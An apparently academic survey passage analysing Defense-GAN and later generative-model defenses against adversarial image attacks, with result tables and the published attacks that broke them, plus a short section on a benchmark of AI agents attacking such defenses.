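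Even if it did, the theorem would not cover attacked images. Samangouei and colleagues only hypothesize that the search removes adversarial noise, because this noise follows a different distribution from the training images. Even with a perfect generator, an attack of size $\epsilon$ can leave the nearest generated image up to $2\epsilon$ from the original, as with any exact projection, and the classifier is not guaranteed to label that image correctly. The theorem also concerns the best possible code, while the defense uses the best one that a limited search finds.

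### How the search can fail

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, studied this kind of search on two-dimensional data, where they could plot every step. Some searches started on the wrong piece of the data and got stuck there. Others ended between the pieces, at points that belong to no class.

They proved that a continuous generator has to produce such in-between points if its latent codes come from fewer Gaussian clusters than the data has separate pieces. A standard GAN draws its codes from a single Gaussian. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown such points in a row of digits where a 1 turns into a 5 as the code moves along a straight line. If an attacked image lies near one of these in-between shapes, the search may return that shape, and the classifier then has to label an image that has no correct label.

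Jang and colleagues took points on two interlocking half-circles and moved each a distance of 0.2 at right angles to the curve. A perfect projection would have returned them to their original positions. With a generator that used no class information, the search left them an average of 0.647 from those positions, over three times the size of the attack. Using a generator with one Gaussian per class and starting the search once from each Gaussian reduced this to 0.148. These generators were small invertible networks, not GANs, so the numbers don't apply to images, but both failures could occur there too.

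### Results on digits, clothes and faces

Samangouei and colleagues tested attackers with very different levels of knowledge. Their white-box attacker knows the classifier, the generator and the search, including its random starting codes. The table gives accuracy in percent for classifier A, one of their four. The FGSM attack and the FGSM images used for adversarial training both had a budget of 0.3. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the classifier sorts by gender.

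| Data and white-box attack | Clean, no defense | Attacked: no defense | MagNet | Adversarial training | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 99.7 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 65.1 | 98.8 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 99.7 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 98.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 93.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 79.7 | 87.9 |
| CelebA, FGSM | 96.5 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 92.6 |
| CelebA, Carlini–Wagner | 96.5 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 56.9 | 82.1 |

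Defense-GAN used 200 steps on all three datasets, with ten starts for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and two for CelebA. It far outperformed the defenses it was compared with, but those defenses were weak. Meng and Chen had already conceded that MagNet fails against a white-box attacker, and one-step adversarial training is known to break down under stronger attacks.

The black-box attacker trains a substitute network on 150 images plus synthetic ones that the classifier has labeled. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute to create adversarial images and sends them to the defended classifier.

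On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Defense-GAN kept between 88.4% and 93.6% accuracy over eight pairings of classifier and substitute. On Fashion-MNIST, it kept only 37.2% to 58.6%. Classifier A scored 93.5% on clean Fashion-MNIST images. Under attacks from two substitutes, it scored 51.3% and 36.5% without a defense, and 58.6% and 47.9% with Defense-GAN, which therefore recovered only a small part of the loss. Adversarial training did better for three of the four classifiers on this dataset, although it had the advantage of training on the attack used in the test. Its results were also erratic, with accuracy as low as 11.2% for one MNIST classifier.

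Samangouei and colleagues attribute the poor Fashion-MNIST results to the budget, since a change of 0.3 makes many of the clothes hard even for a person to recognize. Accuracy did fall sharply as the budget grew. With 400 steps, another classifier kept 88.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, 74.9% at 0.2 and 51.3% at 0.3. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 98.6%, 97.7% and 93.1%. Samangouei and colleagues nevertheless call Defense-GAN "consistently effective" in their abstract, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated that assessment in 2025.

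The Defense-GAN paper reports no result for CIFAR-10, the main test for both MagNet and PixelDefend. CelebA has color photographs, but they all show centered faces and fall into only two classes. A generator for CIFAR-10 has to produce frogs, ships and trucks from any angle. Samangouei and colleagues warn that GANs are hard to train and that a badly trained one lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

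### More steps and more starts

The table shows how the number of steps affects accuracy (in percent) on MNIST with ten starts, for clean images and for black-box FGSM images with a budget of 0.3.

| Steps $L$ | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.7 | 95.7 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Attacked | 79.6 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 90.8 |

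As the search takes more steps, accuracy on clean images keeps rising, but accuracy on attacked images peaks at around 400 steps and then falls. The search minimizes the distance to the attacked image, because that is the only image the defender has. Early steps get the overall shape of the digit right, and later steps match finer details, including some that the attack added.

Defense-GAN works best when its search stops early, before the reconstruction picks up fine detail. This undermines the idea of projection, because if the nearest image in the generator's range were the best one to classify, searching longer would never hurt. The defender also can't find the best stopping point by testing on clean images, since accuracy on those is highest with the longest search. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to tune the number of search steps and starting points without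 knowing the attack.

The number of starts matters even more. These results are for 100 steps.

| Starts $R$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.4 | 86.2 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| Attacked | 53.3 | 67.2 | 82.0 | 89.6 | 94.6 |

With a single start, the classifier gets almost 30% of clean digits wrong. If every start had an independent 70% chance of success and the closest image were always the right one, accuracy would be 91% with two starts and 99.8% with five. Actual accuracy is lower, so some digits must be harder to find than others. Twenty starts of 100 steps also did better on attacked digits than ten starts of any length. Extra starts help the search find the right digit, but if each one runs for more steps, it eventually begins to copy the noise.

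Extra starts helped much less on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. Going from one start to ten raised accuracy on attacked images from 35.0% to 48.1%. Going from 25 steps to 1,600 raised it from 40.4% to 53.4%, a slightly larger gain than on MNIST.

### Detection and speed

The search also yields a detector, which flags an input as an attack if

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 > \theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$. This is MagNet's reconstruction error with a search in place of the autoencoder. It worked well with many steps and starts. With few starts, the search often fails on clean images too, and their large errors look like attacks. At small budgets, the detector missed many attacks unless it also rejected many clean images.

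Samangouei and colleagues tested the detector only on FGSM, which is easy to detect because its changes can be large. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM can change an MNIST digit by a squared L2 distance of up to 70.6. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended MNIST classifier needed an average L2 change of only 1.64, or about 2.7 when squared.

Reconstructing one MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image with 200 steps and ten starts took 0.675 seconds on a single GPU. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps. The starts run in parallel, so ten take only about a quarter longer than one. At this speed, reconstructing the 10,000 test images takes almost two hours.

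### The argument that gradients cannot get through

Samangouei and colleagues expected the search itself to stop white-box attackers. To compute how a change in the pixels affects the label, an attacker has to compute how it affects the final code $z_L$. Each gradient step computes a code from the previous one, so the attacker has to differentiate through all $L$ steps. The researchers argue that this becomes increasingly prohibitive as $L$ grows.

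Differentiating one step of the search shows what is involved. Let $A_l$ be the matrix of derivatives of $z_l$ with respect to the pixels, $J_l$ the derivatives of the generator at $z_l$, and $H_l$ the second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to the code. Then

$$A_{l+1} = (I - \eta_l H_l)\, A_l + 2\eta_l J_l^\top.$$

Each step of the search multiplies the previous derivatives by a new matrix. Where the distance curves downward, this scales the derivatives by a facter greater than 1, and a factor of 1.1 over 200 steps makes them about 190 million times larger. An attack that backpropagates through the search can therefore easily get useless gradients.

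But the attacker doesn't have to follow it backward. Once the search has settled at a minimum, further steps change nothing, so $A_{l+1} = A_l$ and the equation reduces to

$$A = 2H^{-1}J^\top,$$

provided $H$ is invertible. The number of steps has dropped out. What remains is a system of linear equations with one unknown per entry of the latent code for each pixel, and the attacker needs only its product with a single gradient. So the better the search does its job, the less the argument protects it. BPDA skips the derivative of the search entirely, and Athalye and colleagues used it to cut accuracy on MNIST to 55%.

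The attacks in the Defense-GAN paper did backpropagate through all the steps. The paper ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 100 iterations with a learning rate of 10. It fixed the constant $c$, the weight on success, at 100, whereas Carlini and Wagner search for a good value. This version was weak even against the undefended classifier A, which kept 14.1% accuracy on MNIST. The attack has no limit on the size of the change and normally reduces accuracy to zero.

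The FGSM results on Fashion-MNIST are more informative. At the same budget of 0.3, the black-box attacker reduced classifier A's accuracy to 58.6% or 47.9%, while the white-box attacker left it at 87.9%. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box attacks among the symptoms of obfuscated gradients. The white-box result also weakens the explanation that a budget of 0.3 makes the clothes unrecognizable, because both attackers had that budget.

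Samangouei and colleagues support their argument with one measurement. Under white-box FGSM on MNIST, classifier A scored 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200, and they conclude that the longer loop made it more robust. But a short search also reconstructs clean digits badly. For the classifier in the table of steps, clean accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range, so the white-box attack may have had almost no effect at either setting.

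Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations. At 0.675 seconds per reconstruction, 10,000 iterations against Defense-GAN would take a little under two hours per image, plus the time to compute the gradients.

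## Three attacks on Defense-GAN's projection step

Carlini and Wagner's attack has no limit on how far it may change an image, so it should succeed on nearly every input to any classifier. But it rarely succeeded against Defense-GAN in Samangouei and colleagues' white-box tests on MNIST. Their four classifiers got 96.2% to 99.7% of clean digits right, and with Defense-GAN they still got 91.6% to 98.9% right under attack.

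An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace a 7 with a clean 4, so these failures are a sign of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues concluded that backpropagating through Defense-GAN's search had broken the gradients. Three later attacks avoid that backpropagation in different ways.

### Searching inside the generator's range

Athalye and colleagues bypassed the loop with a change of variables they call reparameterization. Suppose a defense runs its input through a loop $g$ before the classifier $f$. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Then $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, and the attacker can optimize over $z$ without differentiating $g$. If the loop projects images onto a generator's range, the generator $G$ can serve as $h$, because the point of the range nearest to $G(z)$ is $G(z)$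 itself.

The attack therefore looks for a latent code whose image is close to the original $x$ but gets the wrong label:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)).$$

As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, $\ell$ rewards misclassification and $c$ sets its weight. The search starts from the code whose image is closest to $x$ and runs for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per digit. Each step differentiates through the generator only once, so the gradients neither vanish nor explode.

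This attack found a misclassified image in the generator's range for every digit. The average distortion was 1.46 times what the same kind of attack needed on a classifier with no defense. A perfect projector would return each of these images unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify it. Athalye and colleagues therefore say that the principle behind Defense-GAN has 0% accuracy.

The factor of 1.46 may even overstate how much projection helps. Most real digits lie a little outside the range, so this attack's distortion includes the distance to the range as well as the distance along it. Suppose the range is flat, the original lies 1 away from it, and the label changes after a move of 1.5 along it. The nearest misclassified image in the range is then $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.8$ away. But an attacker facing a perfect projector would only need to move the original 1.5 parallel to the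 range, because the projector would then map it to that same misclassified image.

### Why the real defense resisted

The attack failed on the actual Defense-GAN because the defense's search is an imperfect projection. The search starts from random codes, takes a limited number of steps, and often ends at a code near the attacker's but not equal to it, so the classifier receives a slightly different digit. An attack optimized for the smallest successful change ends just past the decision boundary, where even a small shift can restore the correct label.

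Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, as they had against PixelDefend, but added a penalty on the L2 distance. This attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55% at a budget of 0.0051 per pixel. When Carlini (2018) presented the work at a conference, he listed Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for others because "We were able to break it only partially".

The two-dimensional example with the classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 - 5x_2)$ suggests why BPDA struggled. Exact projection sets $x_2$ to zero, so only horizontal moves matter and the true gradient of the combined score is $(1, 0)$. BPDA uses the classifier's own gradient, $(1, -5)$. An attacker who follows it from $(1, 0)$ has to move by $(-1, 5)$ to reach the boundary, an L2 distance of 5.1, although $(-1, 0)$ would be enough. The projection erases the vertical part of the move, which accounts for most of that distance. Penalizing distance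 doesn't help, because the penalty shrinks the horizontal and vertical parts in the same proportion.

With an L-infinity budget, the wasted movement in this example would not reduce the allowance for useful movement, since each coordinate has its own limit. This may partly explain why BPDA did so much better against PixelDefend, which Athalye and colleagues attacked under L-infinity. PixelDefend is also designed to stay closer to its input.

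*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer purifiers. BPDA remains effective against blurring and JPEG compression, which mostly preserve an image's structure, but is much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which noticeably alter even clean images.

### How large a change the budget allows

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and 0.0051 × 784 is almost exactly 4. It is unclear whether this 4 is the L2 distance or its square. The budget could therefore be an L2 change of 4, equivalent to turning 16 black pixels fully white, or an L2 change of 2, equivalent to turning 4 black pixels fully white.

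Athalye and colleagues report the average distortion for the undefended classifier as 1.45 before normalization and 0.0019 per pixel. Since 1.45 / 784 is about 0.0019, they divide by 784, the number of pixels, but it is unclear whether they square the L2 distance first, as the objective of their attack does. They describe the measure as root-mean-square distortion normalized by the number of pixels, which, taken literally, matches neither calculation. If they did square the distance, the factor of 1.46 for the attack inside the generator's range would shrink to $\sqrt{1.46}$, or about 1.21, in ordinary L2 distance.

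### Pairs of latent codes

In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) independently developed nearly the same defense as Defense-GAN and found that a search inside the generator's range defeats it in principle. The 2019 version adds a more general search, called the overpowered attack, and an adapted form that works on the real Defense-GAN.

They start from a simple projection defense that they built only to attack. It searches for the code $z$ that best reproduces the input, rejects the input if $G(z)$ is $\eta$ or more away, and otherwise classifies $G(z)$. To fool it, an attacker needs a real image $x$ and a changed image $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of it, both of which pass the rejection test but get different labels. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the codes that the defense finds for them. The path from $G(z)$ to $x$ to $x'$ to $G(z')$ has a length of at most $\eta + \epsilon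 + \eta$, so by the triangle inequality

$$\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + \epsilon.$$

Every successful attack therefore corresponds to a pair of codes whose images lie this close together but get different labels. The overpowered attack looks for such pairs directly:

$$\max_{z, z'} \ \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + \epsilon,$$

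where $C$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much its two outputs differ. With $\eta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, for example, the two images may be up to 3.5 apart.

The name refers to an attacker with powers that no real attacker has. This attacker can choose both images and the codes that the defense ends up with, however badly the defense's own search works. If even this attacker can't find a pair with very different outputs, no real attack can change the output much either. The maximum is therefore useful as a safety guarantee in theory, but gradient steps aren't guaranteed to find the true maximum.

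The reverse does not hold, because a pair with different labels may have no real image near it, and the defense may never return those two codes. Jalal and colleagues state that the overpowered attack cuts the accuracy of their simple defense to 0%, but that figure can only apply to an ideal projection. When they ran the attack on CelebA face photographs, none of the images it found changed the label after passing through the actual search. They attribute this to the inaccuracy of the projection, which had also stopped Athalye and colleagues.

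### Averaging over the defense's errors

To break Defense-GAN itself, Jalal and colleagues needed an attack that would start from a given test image and still work despite Defense-GAN's inaccurate search. They combined a search inside the generator's range with expectation over transformation (EOT), a general technique for attacking randomized defenses.

If a defense applies a random change $t$ to the input, an attack computed for one draw of $t$ may fail on the next. EOT instead optimizes the average over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

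$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

so the attacker draws several values of $t$ at each step, computes a gradient for each, and follows the mean.

Athalye and colleagues had used EOT on two other randomized defenses. One switches off random neurons, and averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031. The other randomly resizes and pads each ImageNet picture. It kept 32.8% accuracy when its inventors attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and they thought attacking it over a larger set would be computationally impossible. EOT over the full range of patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the defense ten times out of ten.

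Defense-GAN's randomness comes from its starting codes. Running the real search for each draw would be very slow, because a single reconstruction took 0.675 seconds and Jalal and colleagues average over 100 draws per step. They added random noise to the generated image instead, as a cheap stand-in for the error of the search. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack solves

$$\max_{z} \ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\Big(C\Big(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big),\, y\Big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051.$$

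Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct class, and $\tau$ is Gaussian noise rescaled to have length $\sigma$. As printed, the constraint uses the unsquared distance and so allows an L2 change of 4.

To illustrate the averaging, suppose the search is equally likely to land on an image itself, slightly to one side of it, or slightly to the other. At image A, the wrong class leads by 3, but on both sides it trails by 2. At image B, it leads by 1 in all three places. An attack without noise selects A, which fools the defense only a third of the time. On average, the wrong class trails by a third of a point around A and leads by 1 around B, so an attack with noise selects B, which fools the defense every time.

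Jalal and colleagues enforce the budget by adding $\lambda\,(0.0051 - \|G(z) - x\|_2 / 784)$ to the objective, where $\lambda$ is a multiplier. While $G(z)$ is over the budget, the term in parentheses is negative and $\lambda$ grows, until getting closer to $x$ matters more than the label. Once $G(z)$ is within the budget, $\lambda$ falls. The attack starts from the code that best reproduces $x$, makes several attempts, and keeps the best result.

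### Accuracy of 3% and 5%

They tested two versions of Defense-GAN on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. The first, used by Athalye and colleagues, ran the search for 20,000 steps from each of 20 starts. Noise of length 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 3%, compared with 55% under BPDA. The second used Samangouei and colleagues' original settings, 200 steps from each of ten starts, which give reconstructions that vary much more from one run to the next. Against this version, the attack tried six noise lengths from 1 to 3.5 for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%.

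The 3% result against the longer search is easier to interpret because the attack used a single noise length for all images. Against the original settings, some of the successes could be due to luck if the attacker chose among the six noise lengths by trying the resulting images on the defense. Six independent tries, each with a 40% chance of success, would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

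It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement over the first attack comes from the noise. Athalye and colleagues searched inside the range for the smallest change that would work, which averaged 0.0027 per pixel. Jalal and colleagues allowed nearly twice that and pushed as far into the wrong class as this limit permitted. An image deep inside the wrong class would stay misclassified despite small search errors, even without averaging.

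No search length works well for the defender. A long search comes closer to a perfect projection, but adversarial examples inside the generator's range defeat even that. If the search is short, its result is less predictable, but it reconstructs clean digits worse and the attacker can compensate with stronger noise.

How bad 3% accuracy is depends on the attack's budget, which is unclear. In tests by Jalal and colleagues, a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method kept 90% accuracy on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.5 and 76% at 2.5. If the budget of 0.0051 per pixel corresponds to an L2 change of 2, Defense-GAN is far less robust than that network. If it corresponds to 4, these figures don't allow a comparison. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still cites this attack as the one that broke Defense-GAN.

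### Differentiating only the last few steps

Both attacks inside the range are limited to images the generator can produce. In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) returned to attacking through the search and allowed any image, including ones the generator cannot produce. They needed the derivative of the final code $z^*$ with respect to the pixels. At a minimum of the squared distance, this derivative is $2H^{-1}J^\top$, where $J$ contains the generator's derivatives and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the squared distance. They thought inverting $H$ at every step of the attack would take too much computation for long codes.

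Their inversion attack avoids the inverse by replaying only the end of the search:

1. It runs the full search and finds $z^*$.
2. From $z^*$ it takes five steps uphill, away from the minimum.
3. From there it takes gradient steps back down to $z^*$, and differentiates only through these.

Larger steps explore more of the surface around the minimum, but if they are too large, descent does not lead back to $z^*$. The attack therefore uses the largest step size at which descent still returns to $z^*$.

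The few steps are enough because the early part of a search has little influence on where it ends. Near the minimum, $H$ and $J$ hardly change, and differentiating through $T$ steps of size $\eta$ gives

$$2\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (I - \eta H)^t J^\top,$$

which approaches $2H^{-1}J^\top$ as $T$ grows. Chen and colleagues prove a result of this form, assuming that the search has really reached a minimum, that the steps are small enough and that the uphill walk stays close by.

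In a direction with curvature $h$, five steps recover a share $1 - (1 - \eta h)^5$ of the true derivative. This share is 97% if $\eta h = 0.5$, 41% if it is 0.1 and 5% if it is 0.01. The attack therefore gives too little weight to directions in which the code barely affects the image. But unlike BPDA, it uses little of the budget on changes that the projection would erase, because every term contains $J^\top$, which discards changes that the generator can't reproduce.

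The attack minimizes the same kind of objective as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. It runs once from the clean image and once from an adversarial image, much like those of Athalye and colleagues, that lies inside the generator's range. It then keeps the result with the smaller change. Chen and colleagues also trained a network to predict a good starting code, which reduced the search from 300 steps to 150.

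### Smaller changes than BPDA needs

They tested Defense-GAN on two-class tasks, telling 3s from 5s in MNIST and planes from horses in CIFAR-10. The table shows the average L2 change on MNIST for different lengths of the latent code.

| Length of the latent code | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion attack | 5.76 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| BPDA | 11.60 | 9.24 | 7.13 |

The pixel values here run from −1 to 1, so these distances are twice as large as on the usual scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale, they are about 2.8 to 2.9 for the inversion attack and 3.6 to 5.8 for BPDA. They still aren't comparable with the other results on Defense-GAN, because the images are 32 × 32 pixels and there are only two classes. An attacker has to turn a 3 into a 5, whereas in the ten-class task any of nine wrong labels will do.

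The comparison within the table is fair because both attacks had the same objective and 75 steps. BPDA becomes less effective as the code gets shorter, while the inversion attack is hardly affected. A generator with a short code can reproduce fewer of the changes that BPDA makes, so projection removes more of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that BPDA worked as well as it did for Athalye and colleagues because their generator was powerful, with a code of 128 numbers.

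In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the inversion attack also reduced accuracy more than BPDA did at the same distortion. The other method in the comparison estimates gradients from the defense's outputs on 50 noisy copies of the image. It needs a full search for each copy, so it takes about 100 times as much computation as the inversion attack.

### Holes in the latent space

Chen and colleagues then examined the images that Defense-GAN passed to the classifier when the attack succeeded. Many were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class, rather than the ordinary digits that the projection was meant to produce. Chen and colleagues call the codes that produce these shapes "holes" in the latent space. If the generator can make shapes between a 3 and a 5, an attacker doesn't need to find a clear 5 that is close to a clear 3.

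Jang and colleagues' theorem on in-between points predicts such shapes, since Defense-GAN draws all its codes from one Gaussian and the digits probably form at least one piece per class. In their two-dimensional tests, giving each class its own Gaussian also helped on shapes other than the half-circles. After attacks of size 0.2, it cut the search's average error from 1.52 to 0.44 on spirals and from 0.70 to 0.18 on circles. Even the error on circles was still nearly as large as the attack.

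Chen and colleagues tried to keep the search out of the holes by restricting the codes. The generator was trained on codes with entries drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so they added a penalty, based on a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, that grows when the entries of $z$ don't look like such draws. The search still returned images unlike the data, and they concluded that the holes are probably everywhere in the latent space of an ordinary GAN and hard to detect.

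The penalty is weak because it treats the entries of the code as a sample and ignores their order. Shuffling the entries of a good code leaves the penalty unchanged, although the generator may then produce an entirely different image. Codes between two classes can also be typical draws, because a single Gaussian doesn't mark the border between a 3 and a 5.

Even so, Chen and colleagues report that Defense-GAN performed comparably to adversarial training in their tests. This is more favorable than the 3% accuracy that Jalal and colleagues measured, although the tasks and budgets differ. Even by this result, Defense-GAN only matches adversarial training, which needs no generator and no search for each image.

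### AI agents as attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this kind of work. The agents received the code of published defenses and had to produce adversarial images that defeat them. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images. The best ensemble of agents succeeded against 37% of the implementations from real research projects and 87% of a set rewritten as clean teaching exercises. A single agent running Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations. These figures come from 2025 models, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

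MagNet, which has ordinary gradients, was among the easy targets. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that five of six agent setups cut the accuracy of one MagNet implementation from 71.1% to 0.4% or less. The agents' attacks did not reduce the accuracy of Yoon and colleagues' score-based purifier, which was 85.3% without an attack and at least 85.5% under attack.

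The agents had to get each defense running, then make it differentiable, then attack it with one gradient step, and finally with many. The best agent in the March version got 31 of the 51 research implementations running and made 22 of them differentiable, but reached a working iterative attack on only 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients that pointed in useless directions, the agents never found a correct way around them. People had needed several attempts to solve the same problem for Defense-GAN.

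Defense-GAN is not among the 46 papers in the benchmark. Most candidates were left out because their old code would no longer run. Samangouei and colleagues wrote Defense-GAN in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. None of the agents in the March version broke any of the 16 implementations that used that version of TensorFlow.

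## Encoders and generative classifiers built to replace Defense-GAN's search

Defense-GAN takes hundreds of gradient steps from several random starts to find a latent code for one image. A trained encoder, a network that maps an image straight to a code, does this in a single pass. But it also makes the defense easier to attack. The encoder, decoder and classifier are three ordinary networks in a row, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through all of them and run standard PGD. MagNet, APE-GAN and the guided denoiser had the same structure, and white-box attacks defeated all three.

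### Two variational autoencoders

*Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) and *PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder returns the mean and spread of a Gaussian over codes, and its decoder turns a random draw from that Gaussian into an image. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and any departure of the Gaussian from a standard normal distribution. The second penalty limits how much detail a code can carry.

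Li and Ji trained Defense-VAE on attacked images with the clean originals as targets, much as APE-GAN is trained. They attacked every training image in 12 ways, using FGSM, a randomized FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack at four settings each. Defense-VAE cleaned 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images in 9 seconds, compared with 442 for Defense-GAN. Under black-box FGSM on Fashion-MNIST, where Defense-GAN had done badly, Defense-VAE averaged 76.8% accuracy and Defense-GAN 49.1%. However, Defense-VAE had been trained on FGSM images with the same perturbation budget.

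Li and Ji's defense did much worse on an attack it had not been trained on. When they left Carlini and Wagner's attack out of the training set, accuracy under that attack fell from 87.0% to 43.5% for one Fashion-MNIST classifier. Adding training images from DeepFool, an attack that makes similar changes, raised accuracy to 85.1%.

PuVAE trains on clean images and their labels. Its encoder and decoder also take a class label as input, so at test time it reconstructs the image once for each of the ten classes and gives the classifier the reconstruction closest to the input. This took 0.11 seconds for 128 MNIST images, about 130 times faster than Defense-GAN. The two defenses were about equally accurate on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with PuVAE was between 31.7% and 36.4% under every attack, using classifiers that got 80% to 82% of clean images right. Carlini and Wagner's attack normally makes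 tiny changes, so much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 probably comes from PuVAE's reconstruction.

Neither paper reports an attack through the VAE. Li and Ji computed the gradients such an attack needs when they trained one version of their VAE jointly with the classifier, and Hwang and colleagues did so when they trained theirs through a classifier's loss. Li and Ji also copied Defense-GAN's white-box results from its paper, where the attacker did backpropagate through the defense, so their comparison probably favors Defense-VAE.

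### An encoder that starts the search

*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), co-written by two of Defense-GAN's three inventors, uses an encoder only to choose the starting code for the search. The encoder $I$ is trained to invert a finished generator $G$, using no real images. Given a generated image $G(z)$, it learns to recover a code close to $z$ whose image resembles $G(z)$. A discriminator also penalizes reconstructions that don't look like the generator's usual output.

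On CIFAR-10, ordinary search gave reconstructions with a mean squared error of 0.03, and a classifier labeled 44% of them correctly. The encoder alone gave a higher error, 0.10, but the classifier labeled 59% of its reconstructions correctly. The reconstruction closest to the original in pixel values is therefore not always the best one to classify, even for unattacked images.

The speed gain is harder to determine than for the VAEs. Lin and colleagues measure computation as the number of starts times the number of steps. Defense-GAN's usual 200 steps from ten starts therefore count as 2,000, and the 1,000 steps from one start that they used in their attack tests count as 1,000. But Defense-GAN runs its starts in parallel, so the 1,000 consecutive steps could take longer on a GPU than the usual 200.

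They kept the search because they expected it to protect against end-to-end attacks. They tested two attacks that take account of the defense, BPDA and a "reparameterization attack" that follows the gradient through the encoder, generator and classifier and ignores the search steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | MNIST: Defense-GAN | MNIST: encoder and search | Fashion-MNIST: Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST: encoder and search |
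|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 81 | 88 |
| FGSM on the classifier, budget 0.3 | 83 | 78 | 34 | 28 |
| Carlini–Wagner on the classifier | 96 | 99 | 80 | 87 |
| Reparameterization | 92 | 92 | 54 | 49 |
| BPDA | 79 | 87 | 59 | 71 |

The two informed attacks look weak, because one-step FGSM against the bare classifier did more damage to the encoder-and-search defense than either did on both datasets. However, Lin and colleagues give no budget for the informed attacks, so the changes may differ in size. Their BPDA attack also left Defense-GAN at 79% accuracy on MNIST, while Athalye and colleagues had cut it to 55% and Jalal and colleagues to 3%.

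For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, Lin and colleagues left out the BPDA results because the attack added heavy noise to the images. They took this to mean that small changes rarely fool the defense, but an attack with poor gradients would also add heavy noise. Chen and colleagues list the defense as one their inversion attack can handle, but they did not test it.

### One generative model per class

PuVAE chooses among ten reconstructions, each belonging to a class, so its choice is already a kind of classification. It discards that label and runs a classifier on the chosen reconstruction. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already dropped the classifier and used the label as the prediction. They argued that a classifier placed behind a projection is as vulnerable as it was before.

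Their method, Analysis by Synthesis, trains a separate VAE on the images of each class. Let $G_y$ be the decoder for class $y$. Up to a constant, the score of that class is

$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \Big( -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_y(z) - x\|_2^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|_2^2 \Big).$$

A closer match raises the score through the first term, and a more typical latent code raises it through the second. The constant $\sigma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

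Schott and colleagues use the encoders only in training, because an encoder is itself a network that an attacker can fool. At test time they try 8,000 random codes for each class and improve the best one in each class with 50 gradient steps. Labeling one digit therefore requires comparing it with more than 80,000 generated images.

They also tested a binary version that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Each cell in the table gives the median size of the smallest successful change, then the accuracy when the size of the change is capped at a fixed limit. Both figures use the most successful of the attacks they tried on each image.

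| Norm and budget | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues | Analysis by Synthesis | Binary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.5 | 1.1 / 8% | 1.4 / 35% | 2.3 / 80% | 1.3 / 39% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 0.08 / 0% | 0.34 / 88% | 0.23 / 8% | 0.44 / 77% |
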